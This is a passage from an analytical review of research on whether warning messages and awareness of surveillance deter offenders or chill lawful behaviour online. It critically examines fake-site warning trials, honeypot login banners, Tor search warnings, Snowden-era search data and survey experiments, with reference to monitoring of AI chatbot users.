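Software randomly assigned each man who clicked on the advert to a group. The control group went straight to the fake site's front page, which had an "enter" and an "exit" button. Everyone else first saw a full-screen warning and had to choose whether to continue to that page or turn back. Anyone who clicked "enter" waited five seconds and then learned that the site was down for maintenance, so nobody saw any pornography. The researchers counted a man as having turned away if he did not click "enter", whether he left at the warning or at the front page.

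The researchers recorded only each visitor's behaviour and IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection, and excluded bots and repeat visits from the same address. To keep the disguise, they ran the parts of the system on separate servers and put the logo of an invented security product on the warnings. The logo linked to a website for the product, in case a suspicious visitor clicked on it.

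### What the warnings did

*Effects of Automated Messages on Internet Users* (Prichard, Wortley and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial of four warnings with 419 men who clicked on the "barely legal" advert. CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's register of crime-prevention programmes, gives the wording. One warning read "Police may obtain IP addresses to track users", which is close to a monitoring notice. Another stated that viewing the material might be illegal in some countries and lead to arrest. The other two cited health professionals, one on the risk that viewers would become aroused by children and the other on the lasting distress of the women shown. Without a warning, 27 per cent of the men turned away, compared with between 38 and 52 per cent of those who saw one.

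Prichard and colleagues express these differences as odds ratios. The odds of turning away are the number of men who turned away divided by the number who tried to enter. Of the 100 men who saw no warning, 27 turned away and 73 tried to enter, which gives odds of 0.370. Of the 99 who read that the material might be illegal, about 52 turned away and 47 tried to enter, which gives odds of 1.106. Dividing 1.106 by 0.370 gives an odds ratio of 2.99, where a ratio of one would mean that the warning made no difference. The men who saw this warning were a little less than twice as likely to turn away as those who saw none (52 per cent against 27 per cent). The odds ratio is higher than that because it exaggerates differences in likelihood when the event is common. The warning about IP addresses had an odds ratio of 2.64.

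*The effect of therapeutic and deterrent messages on Internet users* (Prichard, Wortley and colleagues, 2024) compared a police-themed warning with messages like those charities use to steer people towards anonymous help. The 474 men in the study had clicked on the same sort of advert. The messages offering help also worked.

*Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images* (Prichard, Scanlan and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial with a fake site that promised free pornography to anyone who uploaded his own sexual picture of a woman. The warning stated that sharing sexual images of people who look under 18 is a crime, and carried the endorsement of Australia's online safety regulator. One version added a nine-second animation in which a man uploads a picture and the police arrest him. In total, 528 men clicked on the site's advert. Of those shown no warning, 60 per cent tried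 to enter the site, against 43 per cent of those shown the text alone and 38 per cent of those shown the text with the animation. The difference between the two warnings could easily be due to chance.

| Fake site | Warning | Men | Turned away | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Barely legal" | None | 100 | 27% | |
| | Police may trace IP addresses | 81 | 49% | 2.64 |
| | May be illegal and lead to arrest | 99 | 52% | 2.99 |
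| | Police theme, with image | 117 | 65% | 5.02 |
| | Offer of help | 120 | 60% | 4.06 |
| | Offer of help, with image | 137 | 53% | 3.05 |
| Image sharing | None | 102 | 40% | |
| | Sharing is a crime | 177 | 57% | 1.98 |
| | The same, with animation | 249 | 62% | 2.45 |

The table leaves out the two health warnings, whose effects were smaller and not statistically reliable (Ó Ciardha, Scanlan and colleagues, 2026, *Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking in a Large-Scale Dark Web CSAM*).

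CrimeSolutions rates this kind of warning "effective" based on two of the comparisons above, those that tested the message about illegality and the text-only message about image sharing.

### How far to trust the effects

These trials measured the actual behaviour of men who had no reason to act differently for a researcher, but the effects are less certain than they appear from the list of odds ratios.

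The two "barely legal" papers seem to share one control group. Scanlan, Watters and colleagues compare the 2024 warnings and the warning about IP addresses with a single unwarned group, 73 per cent of whom tried to enter. The odds ratios published in 2024 fit that figure closely. So all seven warnings are compared with the same 100 men. With a group that size, the share of such men who would enter unwarned could plausibly be anything from 64 to 82 per cent. If these 100 happened to be unusually keen, all seven warnings look more effective than they are, so the 2024 paper does not independently confirm the earlier one.

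The group sizes in the image-sharing trial are odd. Prichard and colleagues correctly explain that their randomising software doesn't guarantee equal groups. But if each man had an equal chance of being assigned to each group, each group would have had about 176 men, give or take 11 or so. Groups of 102 and 249 are far outside that range. Perhaps the software gave the groups unequal chances, which would do no harm. But if men were removed from the control group after assignment, for example because repeat visits were deleted, those who remained might not be comparable with the men in the other groups.

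It is also unclear how much of the effect came from the warning's message and how much from the extra screen. Men who saw a warning could leave there or at the front page, while men in the control group could leave only at the front page. No group saw a neutral screen with a button to continue. In the image-sharing trial, 79 of the 177 men who saw the text warning left at that screen. Those who continued were keener than the control group, as 78 per cent of them clicked "enter" at the front page, against 64 per cent of the unwarned men who reached it. The whole effect came from the warning screen, and some men would probably have left at any extra screen.

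The health warnings are the closest thing to a neutral message. The weaker one turned away 38 per cent, 11 points more than no message. If an interruption alone has roughly that effect, the two police-related messages added another 11 to 14 points. This is a guess, because a health warning has some deterrent effect of its own and the groups were small.

The results for messages offering help make it even harder to attribute the deterrent effect to fear of the police. These messages deterred 53 and 60 per cent, at least as many as the warning that police may trace IP addresses. Something other than a threat evidently stops people too, perhaps shame or learning that someone sees this material as a sign of trouble. A man offered help with his sexual interests may also feel caught, even if the message never mentions the police. Researchers didn't ask the men in any of the trials what they had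 thought, so the data can't separate these reasons.

### Banners on hacked computers

The American trials tested a text much more like a real monitoring notice. The researchers connected computers with weak security to a large university's network and waited for intruders to break in. Each machine rejected every password until a set number of attempts, between 150 and 200 in one experiment, and then let the intruder in. Some machines, chosen at random, displayed a banner at every login. The intruder could use the machine for 30 days before the researchers blocked access.

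The usual banner was more than 80 words of legal prose. It prohibited unauthorised use, threatened criminal and civil penalties, and said that the university monitored and recorded activity and might pass evidence of crime to the police. Many AI companies tell their users the same things in a different tone.

*Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System* (Maimon, Alper and colleagues, 2014) reports two experiments, one with 86 machines and 1,058 intrusions and the other with 502 machines and 3,768 intrusions. The banner made intrusions significantly shorter, which is a case of restrictive deterrence, but it did not reduce their number or make intruders leave at once.

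CrimeSolutions reports a slightly lower total of 971 intrusions for the smaller experiment. The 42 machines with a banner had more intrusions than the 44 without (520 against 451), but the difference was not significant.

The finding that intruders did not leave at once means little, because the researchers counted an intrusion as ending at once only if it was over within five seconds, which is too short to read 80 words of legal English. An intruder who read the whole banner and was scared off would count as undeterred on this measure, and the effect would show up only as a shorter visit.

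Wilson, Maimon and colleagues (2015), in *The Effect of a Surveillance Banner in an Attacked Computer System*, used a much shorter text, which included the sentence "All user activity is being monitored and recorded". They also varied whether surveillance software was running, which divided 660 machines into four groups: banner only, software only, both, and neither. The design could in principle separate the effect of telling people about monitoring from the effect of monitoring them, but the main comparison was between machines with and without the banner. Overall, the banner did not significantly change whether intruders typed any commands on their first visit, or whether they came back. Among longer first visits, intruders who saw the banner were less likely to type commands. Wilson and colleagues claim only "modest support" for restrictive deterrence, which seems right, because the effect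 appears in only part of the data.

An intruder who only logs in has not yet done much harm, so Testa, Maimon and colleagues (2017), in *Illegal Roaming and File Manipulation on Target Computers*, looked at commands for moving around the machine and for changing who can use its files. The warning banner had no significant effect on either type of command across all intruders. It reduced commands by intruders with an ordinary user's account, but not by those with administrator rights, who can do anything on the machine and accounted for 415 of the 553 intrusions analysed.

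The paper by Testa and colleagues probably draws on the same intrusions as the larger of Maimon's experiments, rather than on a third independent experiment, because both involved 502 machines over six months.

CrimeSolutions rates the banners "ineffective", while acknowledging the effect on duration. Its two verdicts on online warnings conflict less than they appear to, because the trials measured different outcomes. The Australian trials counted one click a few seconds after the warning and deleted repeat visits, so if a man turned away from the fake pornography site and came back the next evening, his return would not have counted. The American trials followed each machine for weeks and recorded whether intruders came back.

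### Why intruders shrugged off a warning that stopped other men

The results of the two sets of trials still differ a good deal. Several explanations are possible, but the evidence for each is indirect because no experiment has varied the proposed causes one at a time.

Commitment is the most plausible explanation. The men on GetFit had come to read about bodybuilding, and fewer than 2 per cent of visitors in the image-sharing trial clicked on the advert. Those who clicked had invested only that click, and free pornography was available elsewhere. By the decision rule from criminology, even a very small risk should deter a person with so little to gain. The American intruders had kept guessing passwords until one worked. The timing also differed, because the Australian warnings came before the act and the American banner appeared after the intruders had already broken the law.

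Interviews with men who had offended are consistent with this. In *Pathways and Prevention for Indecent Images of Children Offending*, most participants had never seen an online warning. Those who had seen one closed the page or ignored it, and one recalled, "I carried on". These interviews show that some people ignore warnings, but they can't show how often warnings fail, because a man whom a warning stopped for good would be unlikely to be in a study of offenders.

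Skill may not explain Testa's result, although it is the obvious explanation. According to START, a research consortium based at the University of Maryland, Maimon thought the findings would apply to most computers but not to government or bank networks, which attract more sophisticated hackers. But administrator rights are a poor measure of skill. An intruder gets them by guessing the right account's password, and Steinmetz (2017), in *Ruminations on Warning Banners, Deterrence, and System Intrusion Research*, notes that most intruders in the study had them. These rights also make the machine more useful, so an intruder who has them has more to lose by leaving. Maimon and colleagues found that the banner shortened repeat visits less on machines with a fast connection, which are also more useful. Both results fit an offender who weighs the gain as well as the risk, whether or not he is skilled.

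Some of the intruders were probably automated programs. Few people type 150 passwords by hand, and a program that has guessed a password may log in, record its success and leave. In Wilson's experiment, intruders entered commands in only 1,318 of 2,942 visits. Banners don't deter programs, so automated visits would dilute any effect on humans. As a hypothetical example, if a banner persuaded 25 in every 100 human intruders to leave, but four in five visits were automated, the measured effect would be only 5 in 100, which a trial of ordinary size could easily miss. The shorter visits in Maimon's experiments suggest that at least some intruders read the banner. Automation could explain part of the gap between the Australian and American results, but it can't explain why human intruders with more powerful accounts ignored the banner.

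Belief in the threat may also matter. The Australian warnings were short, and one named a regulator. Prichard and colleagues cite a study in which adolescents rated the warning that "police may be called" over legal pornography as less effective than adults did, possibly because the adolescents knew enough about technology to doubt it. The university's banner looked like the boilerplate on many office computers, and intruders on other continents had good reason to doubt that an American campus would pursue them. No trial measured belief, so nobody knows whether intruders read the banner and dismissed it or didn't read it at all.

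### Warnings where nobody can trace the user

One team has tested warnings on people who have taken trouble to be untraceable, which gives slightly more direct evidence about anonymity. Ahmia is a search engine for sites on Tor, a network that hides its users' IP addresses. Ahmia blocks searches that contain any of 1,281 terms associated with child abuse material and shows a warning instead of results. Ó Ciardha and colleagues studied 140 days of searches in 2025. Of almost 20 million searches, more than 3 million triggered a warning.

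For the first 70 days, Ahmia showed its existing page, which offered several sources of help. For the next 70, it showed one of nine messages, each with a link to an anonymous self-help programme. A neutral message only described the programme. The other eight dealt with the law, the harm to children, the reader's ability to change, or the reader's distress, with a negative and a positive version of each. Ahmia changed the message daily, except that every tenth day it picked one at random for each search, so only seven of the 70 days were a randomised trial in the strict sense.

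The main outcome was whether people clicked a link to get help. On the random days, 12.2 per cent of neutral messages led to a click, and all the other messages had higher click rates, with odds ratios from 1.12 to 1.76. The negative message about harm to children had the highest rate, at roughly one click for every five warnings, and the messages about arrest and punishment fell in the middle. The click rate over the whole campaign was 15.7 per cent, up from 8.7 per cent before it. Ó Ciardha and colleagues attribute part of that rise to a simpler page layout, since even the neutral message had a higher click rate than the old page.

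The margins of error on these figures are probably too narrow. Ahmia doesn't identify its users, so the analysis treats every warning as a separate event, although one person may have triggered dozens. The clicks also don't measure whether anybody went on to use the programme.

The share of searches that triggered a warning, which is the more telling result for deterrence, was about the same during the campaign as before it (odds ratio 0.92, plausible range 0.75 to 1.13). It did not depend on the message, and threatening people with arrest reduced banned searches no more than describing a self-help programme did. Ó Ciardha and colleagues argue that threats to trace users are less credible on Tor, which could explain this. They also suggest that earlier measures on Ahmia had already removed the people who were easiest to deter, because banned searches had fallen by 58 per cent between 2017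 and 2024.

The trial can't show which of these explanations is right, or that warnings fail on Tor. Everyone who entered a banned term saw a warning and had their search blocked, both before and during the campaign. Comparing messages shows which wording does better, but not how people would behave with no warning, so it doesn't isolate the effect of fear of detection.

Protect Children's *Preventive Pathways* (2026), a report by the charity behind the campaign, adds a survey of more than 6,000 people who searched for such material. Of those who had seen a warning, 17 per cent said they had clicked for help or information, and three in four said they had reflected on their behaviour or changed it. "Reflected or changed" is a very broad category and the respondents were self-selected, so the stable rate of banned searches is better evidence.

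### Warnings sent to people whom software had singled out

*Reducing sexual predation and victimization through warnings and awareness among high-risk users* (Takano, Nishiguchi and Toriumi, 2025) reports a trial that followed people for months after a warning on Pigg Party, a Japanese app where mostly young players chat through cartoon avatars. A model used players' recent contacts and activity, but not the content of their messages, to predict who would break the rules on sexual grooming and who would be a target of it. Each day between February and June 2022, the system messaged up to 200 of the highest-risk players in a randomly chosen half of the users. It identified equally high-risk players in the other half and sent them nothing.

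The message told players that their way of playing might get them into trouble and that an algorithm had found it similar to past cases. It also listed three rules, such as not arranging to meet in person. It contained no threat. In the next two weeks, women who had received the message broke the rules 22 per cent less often than comparable women who had not. The gap was still 14 per cent in weeks nine to twelve, then faded. Among men, the gap was 11 per cent in the first two weeks, which may have been due to chance, and there was no difference after that.

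The warnings changed women's behaviour but not men's, which makes it harder to conclude that they deterred predators, who Takano and colleagues think are more likely to be men. Rule-breakers on Pigg Party include children whom a predator has persuaded to send photographs, so some of the women who changed their behaviour were potential victims taking more care. A second message helped women for about four weeks, but a third had no detectable effect. The women may have got used to the messages, or those who needed three may have been the most stubborn.

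This study also measured whether the messages reduced ordinary use, which is rare. Over the following fortnight, players who received a message used the app on as many days as those who did not. Women who received one did chat slightly less at night, when most violations happen. Takano and colleagues count this as safer behaviour, and no doubt some of it was, but some women must also have given up harmless late-night conversations because software had told them they resembled someone in trouble.

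### What happened to the men who turned back

Each of these trials recorded behaviour only on the service that ran it. The records of the fake pornography sites end when a man clicks "enter" or leaves, so they would not show whether he typed the same words into a search engine a minute later. An intruder who left one university machine early could have spent the time he saved on another. Ahmia can't link a user's searches to one another. Takano and colleagues followed their players for 24 weeks, but only on Pigg Party. In every trial, displacement could be anywhere from nil to nearly complete.

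The trials also didn't measure how the warnings affected people with lawful purposes. This omission is odd in the Australian trials, because "barely legal" pornography is legal. When the message that police may trace IP addresses raised the share of men who turned away from 27 to 49 per cent, the additional men gave up a lawful act after reading about surveillance. That is a chilling effect, and this trial provides one of the cleaner measurements of it. Prichard and colleagues interpret the same increase as crime prevention, because they consider the men at risk of moving on to illegal material. Both interpretations may be right about different men, but nobody knows how many would have moved on to illegal material.

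The image-sharing trial has the same ambiguity. Prichard and colleagues accept that some of the men may have been merely curious, with no picture to upload, and that a warning about under-age images may have made them worry about the whole site. They count this as a benefit, since it kept the men away from a site where they might later have shared images. Few people would object to that, but the same effect on a parent, a nurse or a novelist with an alarming question would be a loss. None of the trials recruited such people.

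Ahmia may have warned people looking for something legal without anyone noticing. Its banned terms include ordinary words such as "porn", because sexual searches there are so often for child abuse material. This policy is reasonable for a search engine on Tor, but it guarantees some false positives. Protect Children recommends more precise triggers. Nobody has published how many of the three million warnings were false positives.

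## Lawful searching after surveillance became news

The best evidence about people with a lawful reason to ask an alarming question comes from what they looked up after 6 June 2013. That day, newspapers began publishing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA). The documents described PRISM, a programme that gave the agency data from Google, Microsoft, Yahoo and six other companies.

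PRISM began collecting data from Microsoft in 2007 and from Google in 2009, according to the agency's own slides, but the public learned of it only in June 2013. In a 2014 Pew Research Center survey, 87 per cent of American adults had heard at least a little about the government collecting their communications. Researchers therefore treat the disclosures as a natural experiment, an event outside their control that changes one condition for many people at once.

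This event is useful for the question about AI monitoring because surveillance stayed much the same while awareness of it rose sharply. But a government was doing the monitoring, and a search reveals only a topic, whereas a chatbot user may describe her whole situation. Any effect on chatbot use may therefore differ in size from the effect on searches, even if the direction is the same.

### What an interrupted time series needs

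Almost anyone could have heard the news, so researchers had no unexposed group for comparison. They used an interrupted time series, the same design that measured the British adverts against booters. The usual model is:

views = a + b × month + c × after + d × months since the event + error

Here a is the starting level and b is the monthly trend before the event. "After" is 0 until the event and 1 from then on, so c is the sudden jump or drop, and d is the change in trend. A chilling effect would make c negative, and one that deepened over time would make d negative too.

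Both numbers are differences from a projection of the old trend, so they measure the effect of the news only if certain conditions hold. Researchers must take the date of the event from outside the data, because otherwise they could pick whichever month happened to show a drop. They need enough earlier months to separate the normal trend and seasonal changes from noise, and nothing else may affect the numbers at the same time. A comparison series can reveal such an outside influence if it moved like the main series beforehand and the event did not affect it. The June disclosures have a clear date, but the other conditions are harder to meet.

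### Forty-eight Wikipedia articles

Penney applied this model to Wikipedia in *Chilling Effects* (2016), before he proposed conformity as the cause of chilling. He chose 48 English articles that matched terrorism keywords on a list the US Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. He counted their monthly views from January 2012 to August 2014, which totaled more than 81 million.

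The list includes "dirty bomb" and "car bomb", but also "Nigeria", "pirates" and "recruitment". Penney asked 415 paid online raters how sensitive each topic was on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average was only 2.01. The average was higher, at 2.62, when he asked whether they would avoid the topic if they knew the government was monitoring them, but the wording of that question suggested the motive he was looking for.

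Views averaged 2.78 million a month before June 2013 and 2.25 million afterwards, a fall of 19 per cent, which Penney gives as 19.5 and Common Dreams (2016) rounded to 20. The model instead estimates the sudden drop in June, which came to 995,085 views, or 34 per cent of May's total. Before the paper came out, Pacific Standard's *The Chilling Effect Is Real* reported a fall of "almost 30 percent", which probably also describes the sudden drop.

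The size of the drop depends heavily on the article on Hamas, which drew 928,533 views in November 2012 and 1,220,490 in July 2014, during Israeli operations in Gaza, against about 72,000 in an ordinary month. Leaving it out cuts the drop to 24 per cent but makes the trend look worse. Views then go from rising by 41,000 a month before June to falling by 26,000 a month afterwards, whereas the trend did not change significantly with the article included. Excluding an article whose traffic was inflated by a war is sensible, but Penney's evidence for a lasting chill depends on leaving it out.

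| What Penney measured | Fall |
|---|---|
| Average month after June 2013 against average month before, 48 articles | 19% |
| Sudden drop, 48 articles | 34% |
| Sudden drop, 47 articles (without Hamas) | 24% |
| Sudden drop, 30 articles with the highest sensitivity ratings | 26% |
| Sudden drop, all of English Wikipedia | 15% |
| Sudden drop, 23 articles on domestic security | 19% |
| Sudden drop, 34 articles on infrastructure | 2% |

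Some of the drop was not specific to the terrorism articles, because views of English Wikipedia as a whole fell by 15 per cent in June. Penney subtracts this from the 24 or 25 per cent drop, which leaves about 10 percentage points. One likely reason for the general fall is that many students finish their courses around then, and his model does not adjust for the season. If students made up a larger share of the readers of the terrorism articles than of Wikipedia as a whole, views of those articles would have fallen by more than 15 per cent anyway.

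Penney's other comparison groups lead to very different results. He expected views of articles on domestic security agencies to be unaffected, because reading about an agency such as the Coast Guard should not worry people. Views instead fell by 19 per cent. He describes this drop as not statistically significant, but its p-value in his table is 0.010, well below the usual cut-off of 0.05. The drops for the security articles and the most sensitive terrorism articles differ by about 7 percentage points, and his published standard errors imply a margin of error of roughly 19 points either way, if the two groups vary independently.

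When he corrects for the similarity between neighbouring months, the security articles fall by only 7 per cent and the gap grows to 18 points, but the margin grows to about 24. The infrastructure articles barely fell, so comparing the security articles with them makes the effect look much larger.

If fear of surveillance caused the drop, more sensitive topics should have lost more readers. Readership of the 30 most sensitive articles fell by 26 per cent, barely more than the 24 per cent for the wider group. But in proportion to readership, the trend for those 30 articles changed about twice as sharply, which fits a chilling effect better.

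### The reanalysis for the US government

Penney repeated his analysis as an unpaid expert for the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia and was suing the NSA. The Justice Department paid a statistician to examine it, who rejected both the method and the conclusion in *Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg* (2019).

Salzberg's most striking count is that 35 of the 48 articles had their busiest month before May 2013, and only two had it in May. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because one news event can determine an article's busiest month, and an article that peaked in 2012 could still have lost readers in June 2013. He also complains that only half of the monthly totals lie inside the model's 95 per cent confidence interval. But such an interval normally shows the uncertainty about the trend line, so 95 per cent of the months need not fall inside it.

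Salzberg's point about April is better. With the Hamas article excluded, total views peaked that month, when bombs exploded at the Boston Marathon. If readers looked up terrorism in April and lost interest by June, views would drop without anyone being afraid. High spring figures also steepen the trend line for the earlier months, which makes the June drop look larger. He is also right that a comparison group should behave like the main group before the event. Views of the infrastructure articles had been falling by 11,000 a month, while views of the most sensitive terrorism articles had been rising by 26,000.

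Penney (2019) responded in *Reply Declaration of Jonathon Penney* that the four popular articles Salzberg used as examples, on Pakistan, Iran, Nigeria and Afghanistan, had some of the lowest sensitivity ratings, so a theory about fear predicts little change in their views. Views of the four most sensitive articles, on improvised explosive devices, dirty bombs, car bombs and ammonium nitrate, rose until June and then fell. The ammonium nitrate article had an extreme 138,363 views in April, so Penney also ran the test with that figure replaced by the average of March and May, 49,316, and the pattern held.

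Penney also compared models in which the change came in March, April, May or June, and presented the comparison as disproving the Boston explanation. But monthly totals provide very few numbers for choosing between April and June. Daily counts, available from the same website, would have been a better test because the Boston bombing and the first Snowden story were more than seven weeks apart.

The evidence for a permanent effect is poor. Salzberg added views from July 2015 to November 2018 and found no long-term decline from the levels before June 2013. His later figures begin after a ten-month gap and come from a different source, which may count views differently, but a continuing loss of 26,000 views a month would have been easy to see. According to Penney, Sören Preibusch's study of Bing searches and Tor use found that changes in privacy behaviour "faded quickly". The model of Büchi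 and colleagues would predict this, since people think less about surveillance once the headlines stop.

A chilling effect of around a tenth in the first month is plausible, and it could be much smaller.

### Google searches in 11 countries, then 41

Marthews and Tucker (2014), in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, studied 282 Google search terms in the United States and its ten largest trading partners. Nearly half of the terms came from the Homeland Security list. People at a shared office for start-ups suggested about a hundred more, on embarrassing topics, and the last 50 were Google's top searches of the year. Almost 6,000 online workers each rated one term for how likely it was to get the searcher into trouble with the government or with a friend.

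This design avoids some of the problems with the Wikipedia study. Sensitive and harmless terms appear in the same data for the same weeks, so a general summer slump should affect both. Marthews and Tucker also controlled for the amount of news coverage, which bears on the objection about fading interest. They checked their result against other time windows as well.

*Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance* (Wittes, 2014) printed Tucker's own summary, which said that American searches for government-sensitive terms fell by about 5 per cent. Americans' searches for popular terms and for personal ones such as "herpes" did not change in the same way, according to O'Neal (2015), in *What Americans Actually Do When the Government Is Watching*. In the other countries, people also searched less for personal topics such as "eating disorder".

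That last result is hard to explain. Lumley (2014), in *Who's afraid of the NSA?*, noted that searches in other sensitive categories had fallen too, so either something else was affecting searches or people were worried about the NSA seeing their searches for porn. The breakdown by country resolves this problem for the United States but not for other countries. Solove's idea that people fear exposure as well as punishment could explain the decline there, and so could an unrelated change in what people were searching for.

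The estimates also vary between versions of the research. The revised *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (2015) reports a fall of roughly 10 per cent for the terms that raters thought most likely to cause trouble with the government. By 2017 the data covered 41 countries and 523,340 observations, and Festic and colleagues report that searches fell for both government-sensitive and personal terms. According to *Declaration of Jonathon Penney* (2018), the published chapter, Marthews and Tucker's *The impact of online surveillance on behavior* (2017), found a fall of 4 per cent. Each version found a fall, but they are successive versions of one study, so they do not confirm each other independently.

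These studies all depend on Google Trends, which publishes a relative index instead of counts. Google divides the searches for a term by all searches in that place and period, then scales the result from 0 to 100. Suppose 10 of 1,000 searches are for sensitive topics, and people then make 50 extra searches about football. The sensitive share drops from 1 per cent to 0.95 per cent, a fall of nearly 5 per cent, even though the number of sensitive searches hasn't changed.

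A comparison with popular terms should reveal some of this, but the popular terms in this study are also flawed. Google compiled the list in December 2013, so it can include terms that became popular only after June. Searches for those terms would rise after the disclosures because of how Google chose them, which would widen the gap with the sensitive terms. Google also had few users in China and a minor share of the market in South Korea, so those countries contribute little reliable evidence.

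Surveys suggest a larger effect in the same direction. In a 2013 survey by the writers' organisation PEN, 16 per cent of the American writers who responded said they had avoided searches or websites on controversial topics. Pew found that 34 per cent of Americans who knew about the surveillance had taken at least one step to hide information from the government. But people tend to report more concern about privacy than their behaviour shows, and writers have unusual reasons to worry, so the search data are probably a better guide to ordinary users.

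### Some searchers changed engines

A fall in Google searches may partly reflect people switching to other search engines. DuckDuckGo, a search engine that competes on privacy, gained users after the disclosures. Mark Rosso and colleagues (2020) ran an interrupted time series analysis of its weekly direct traffic from January 2012 to December 2015. Festic and colleagues summarise the result as a strong increase with a break in June 2013.

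Festic and colleagues count this as evidence of chilling, but when someone takes the same question to another search engine, it looks more like displacement. She still gets her answer, although Google records one fewer sensitive search, just as it would if she had given up.

Marthews and Tucker observe that at the end of 2013 DuckDuckGo's traffic was only 0.4 per cent of Google's. Even so, people switching to DuckDuckGo could in principle account for the whole fall in sensitive searches on Google, because those searches are also a small part of Google's traffic. If they made up 1 per cent of it, a 5 per cent fall in them would amount to 0.05 per cent of Google's traffic, an eighth of DuckDuckGo's total. The traffic figures don't show whether this happened, because they include neither what people searched for nor which search engine they had used before.

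### Two laws that did not silence people

Other natural experiments have found little or no chilling. Germany's NetzDG law required large social networks to remove illegal content such as hate speech. Maaß and colleagues (2024) compared more than 33,000 posts and 7 million comments from before and after the law took effect, on ten public Facebook pages of German parties and media outlets. Festic and colleagues report that the share of deleted comments rose slightly for two months, and that there was no further sign of self-censorship in the number or tone of comments.

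This result rests on a substantial amount of data and should count against any claim that people fall silent whenever a government starts to police speech. But the law put its duties on the networks, so commenters had little to fear beyond a deleted comment. Their situation was closer to that of people using an AI service that removes answers than one that reports users.

Hong Kong's national security law threatened individuals with prison. Mak and colleagues (2024) surveyed 504 residents in two waves and found no direct chilling effect on political expression on Facebook. Opponents of the government feared the law more, and people who feared it more managed their privacy more carefully. The people who did so were also more politically engaged. They seem to have stayed active while protecting themselves better, which would be a lawful version of restrictive deterrence.

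A survey is a poor way to find the most frightened people, who may refuse to answer questions about politics or give safe answers. Political opponents also have a strong reason to keep talking, while someone with a passing question about a symbol or a chemical has much less to gain. The Hong Kong result is therefore better evidence about committed users than about casual ones.

### Plotters, students and readers who lost interest

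Wikipedia's page-view counts don't show who the readers were or what they wanted. A student who dropped an essay topic out of fear and a plotter who stopped researching car bombs would both lower the counts, so a government could describe the drop Penney found as deterrence.

Deterred terrorists are unlikely to explain the fall in views of Wikipedia's terrorism articles. Lumley thought there were presumably too few terrorists in the United States to explain the fall in Google searches, and the same argument applies to Wikipedia. Excluding the article on Hamas, the terrorism articles lost 693,617 views in June. If 15 per cent of May's views would have disappeared in the general dip anyway, about 260,000 lost views are left to explain. If 1,000 English-speaking plotters had each been reading 20 of these pages a month, which is surely too high, and the news had stopped them all, they would account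 for 20,000 of those views, or about 8 per cent. Reading an encyclopaedia is also lawful, so a plotter who avoided these pages had not given up an offence, and he could have found the same facts in a library.

Base rates can't show whether people searched less because they were afraid or because they had stopped thinking about Boston. The best evidence on that question is the research on Google searches, which controlled for news coverage and found that in the United States government-sensitive searches fell while personal ones did not. Fear of the government would produce that pattern, and lost interest is a weaker explanation, although the use of a relative index leaves some doubt.

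The number of people deterred also doesn't measure the effect on harm, since one deterred bomber could matter more than thousands of abandoned searches. The share of people who intend misuse also varies by request. If a chatbot company announced that it reports users to the police and questions about extremist symbols then fell by a tenth, nearly all of the people who stopped asking would be parents, students and journalists. If requests for letters imitating a bank fell by a tenth, a large share of those who stopped might be fraudsters.

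## Experiments that remind lawful users they are watched

The Snowden disclosures reached nearly everyone at once, so researchers could not be sure that fear of surveillance caused the changes they saw. Experiments can avoid this problem by reminding a randomly chosen group of people about surveillance and comparing them with people who got no reminder. Participants were doing lawful things, such as reading news or answering a survey, so any holding back counts as a chilling effect rather than deterrence. Reminders usually made people hold back, but only a little, and most of the experiments measured what people felt or intended rather than what they did.

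### Nineteen prompts over six weeks

Festic and colleagues ran the most thorough of these experiments in September and October 2023. They recruited 1,026 German-speaking Swiss internet users through the polling firm YouGov and analysed the 827 who completed at least 12 of 19 prompts. They registered their design in advance, which limited their freedom to choose an analysis after seeing the results. Participants thought the study was about online news.

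Every three days, participants received a notification and a short news article on a sensitive topic, such as online dating or health apps. Each time, they had a 70 per cent chance of getting a version in which both the notification and the article mentioned data collection. In the other version, neither did. The ordinary version of one article covered a new abortion ban in some American states. The surveillance version covered women who were deleting period-tracking apps because they worried about how others might use the data in connection with the ban.

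Participants then said whether they would feel comfortable searching for sensitive information on the topic and, if so, pasted in a link to what they found. They rated from 1 to 5 how comfortable they would feel sharing an opinion on it online. For some topics they also got a personal question, such as whether they had been vaccinated against Covid, and could answer yes, no, or that they did not feel comfortable answering online.

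The main analysis compares each person's own ratings after the two kinds of article. Suppose Ruth rates her comfort at 4.0 after ordinary articles and 3.8 after surveillance articles, while Karl's ratings are 2.0 and 1.8. The within-person effect is the 0.2 points that each of them loses after reading about surveillance. A between-person comparison instead uses each person's average over the whole study. If Ruth happened to get the surveillance version 14 times out of 19 and Karl only 10, their averages would be 3.85 and 1.89. Ruth would be the more comfortable of the two despite reading more about surveillance, because the difference in their temperaments is much larger than the effect of the articles.

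The same people were 0.17 points less comfortable sharing an opinion, on the five-point scale, after reading the surveillance version (plausible range 0.13 to 0.21). For comparison, women were 0.36 points less comfortable than men whichever version they read. The odds ratio was 0.87 for searching and 0.77 for disclosing personal information. If 70 in 100 people would search after an ordinary article, about 67 would do so after one about surveillance. Whatever the starting level, these ratios imply a drop of at most 3.5 percentage points for searching and about 6.5 for disclosing personal information.

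People who happened to read more about surveillance than others did were less comfortable searching, but not reliably less comfortable sharing opinions or disclosing information. Festic and colleagues conclude that chilling is mainly an immediate reaction and need not turn into lasting differences between people. The comparison is too weak to support much of a conclusion either way, because everyone had the same 70 per cent chance of seeing the surveillance version at each prompt. Most people saw it about 13 times, give or take two, so their exposure hardly differed. For opinions, the estimated difference between seeing it every time and never seeing it was −0.42 points, with a plausible range of about −0.93 to +0.09. That range includes zero, the within-person effect and effects several times larger. Properly testing whether the effect accumulates would require a group that went six weeks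 without any reminder, which the researchers did not think feasible.

### From comfort to behaviour

A comfort rating measures an attitude. In the model of Büchi and colleagues, attitudes affect behaviour through intentions, so a change in attitude can produce a smaller change in behaviour. Someone whose rating drops from 4 to 3.8 may still post what she would have posted anyway. The link and the personal question come closer to measuring behaviour, because participants had to do something. But a person who won't show a researcher her search results may still run the search at home, and one who won't tell a survey about her vaccinations has not given up a conversation she wanted to have.

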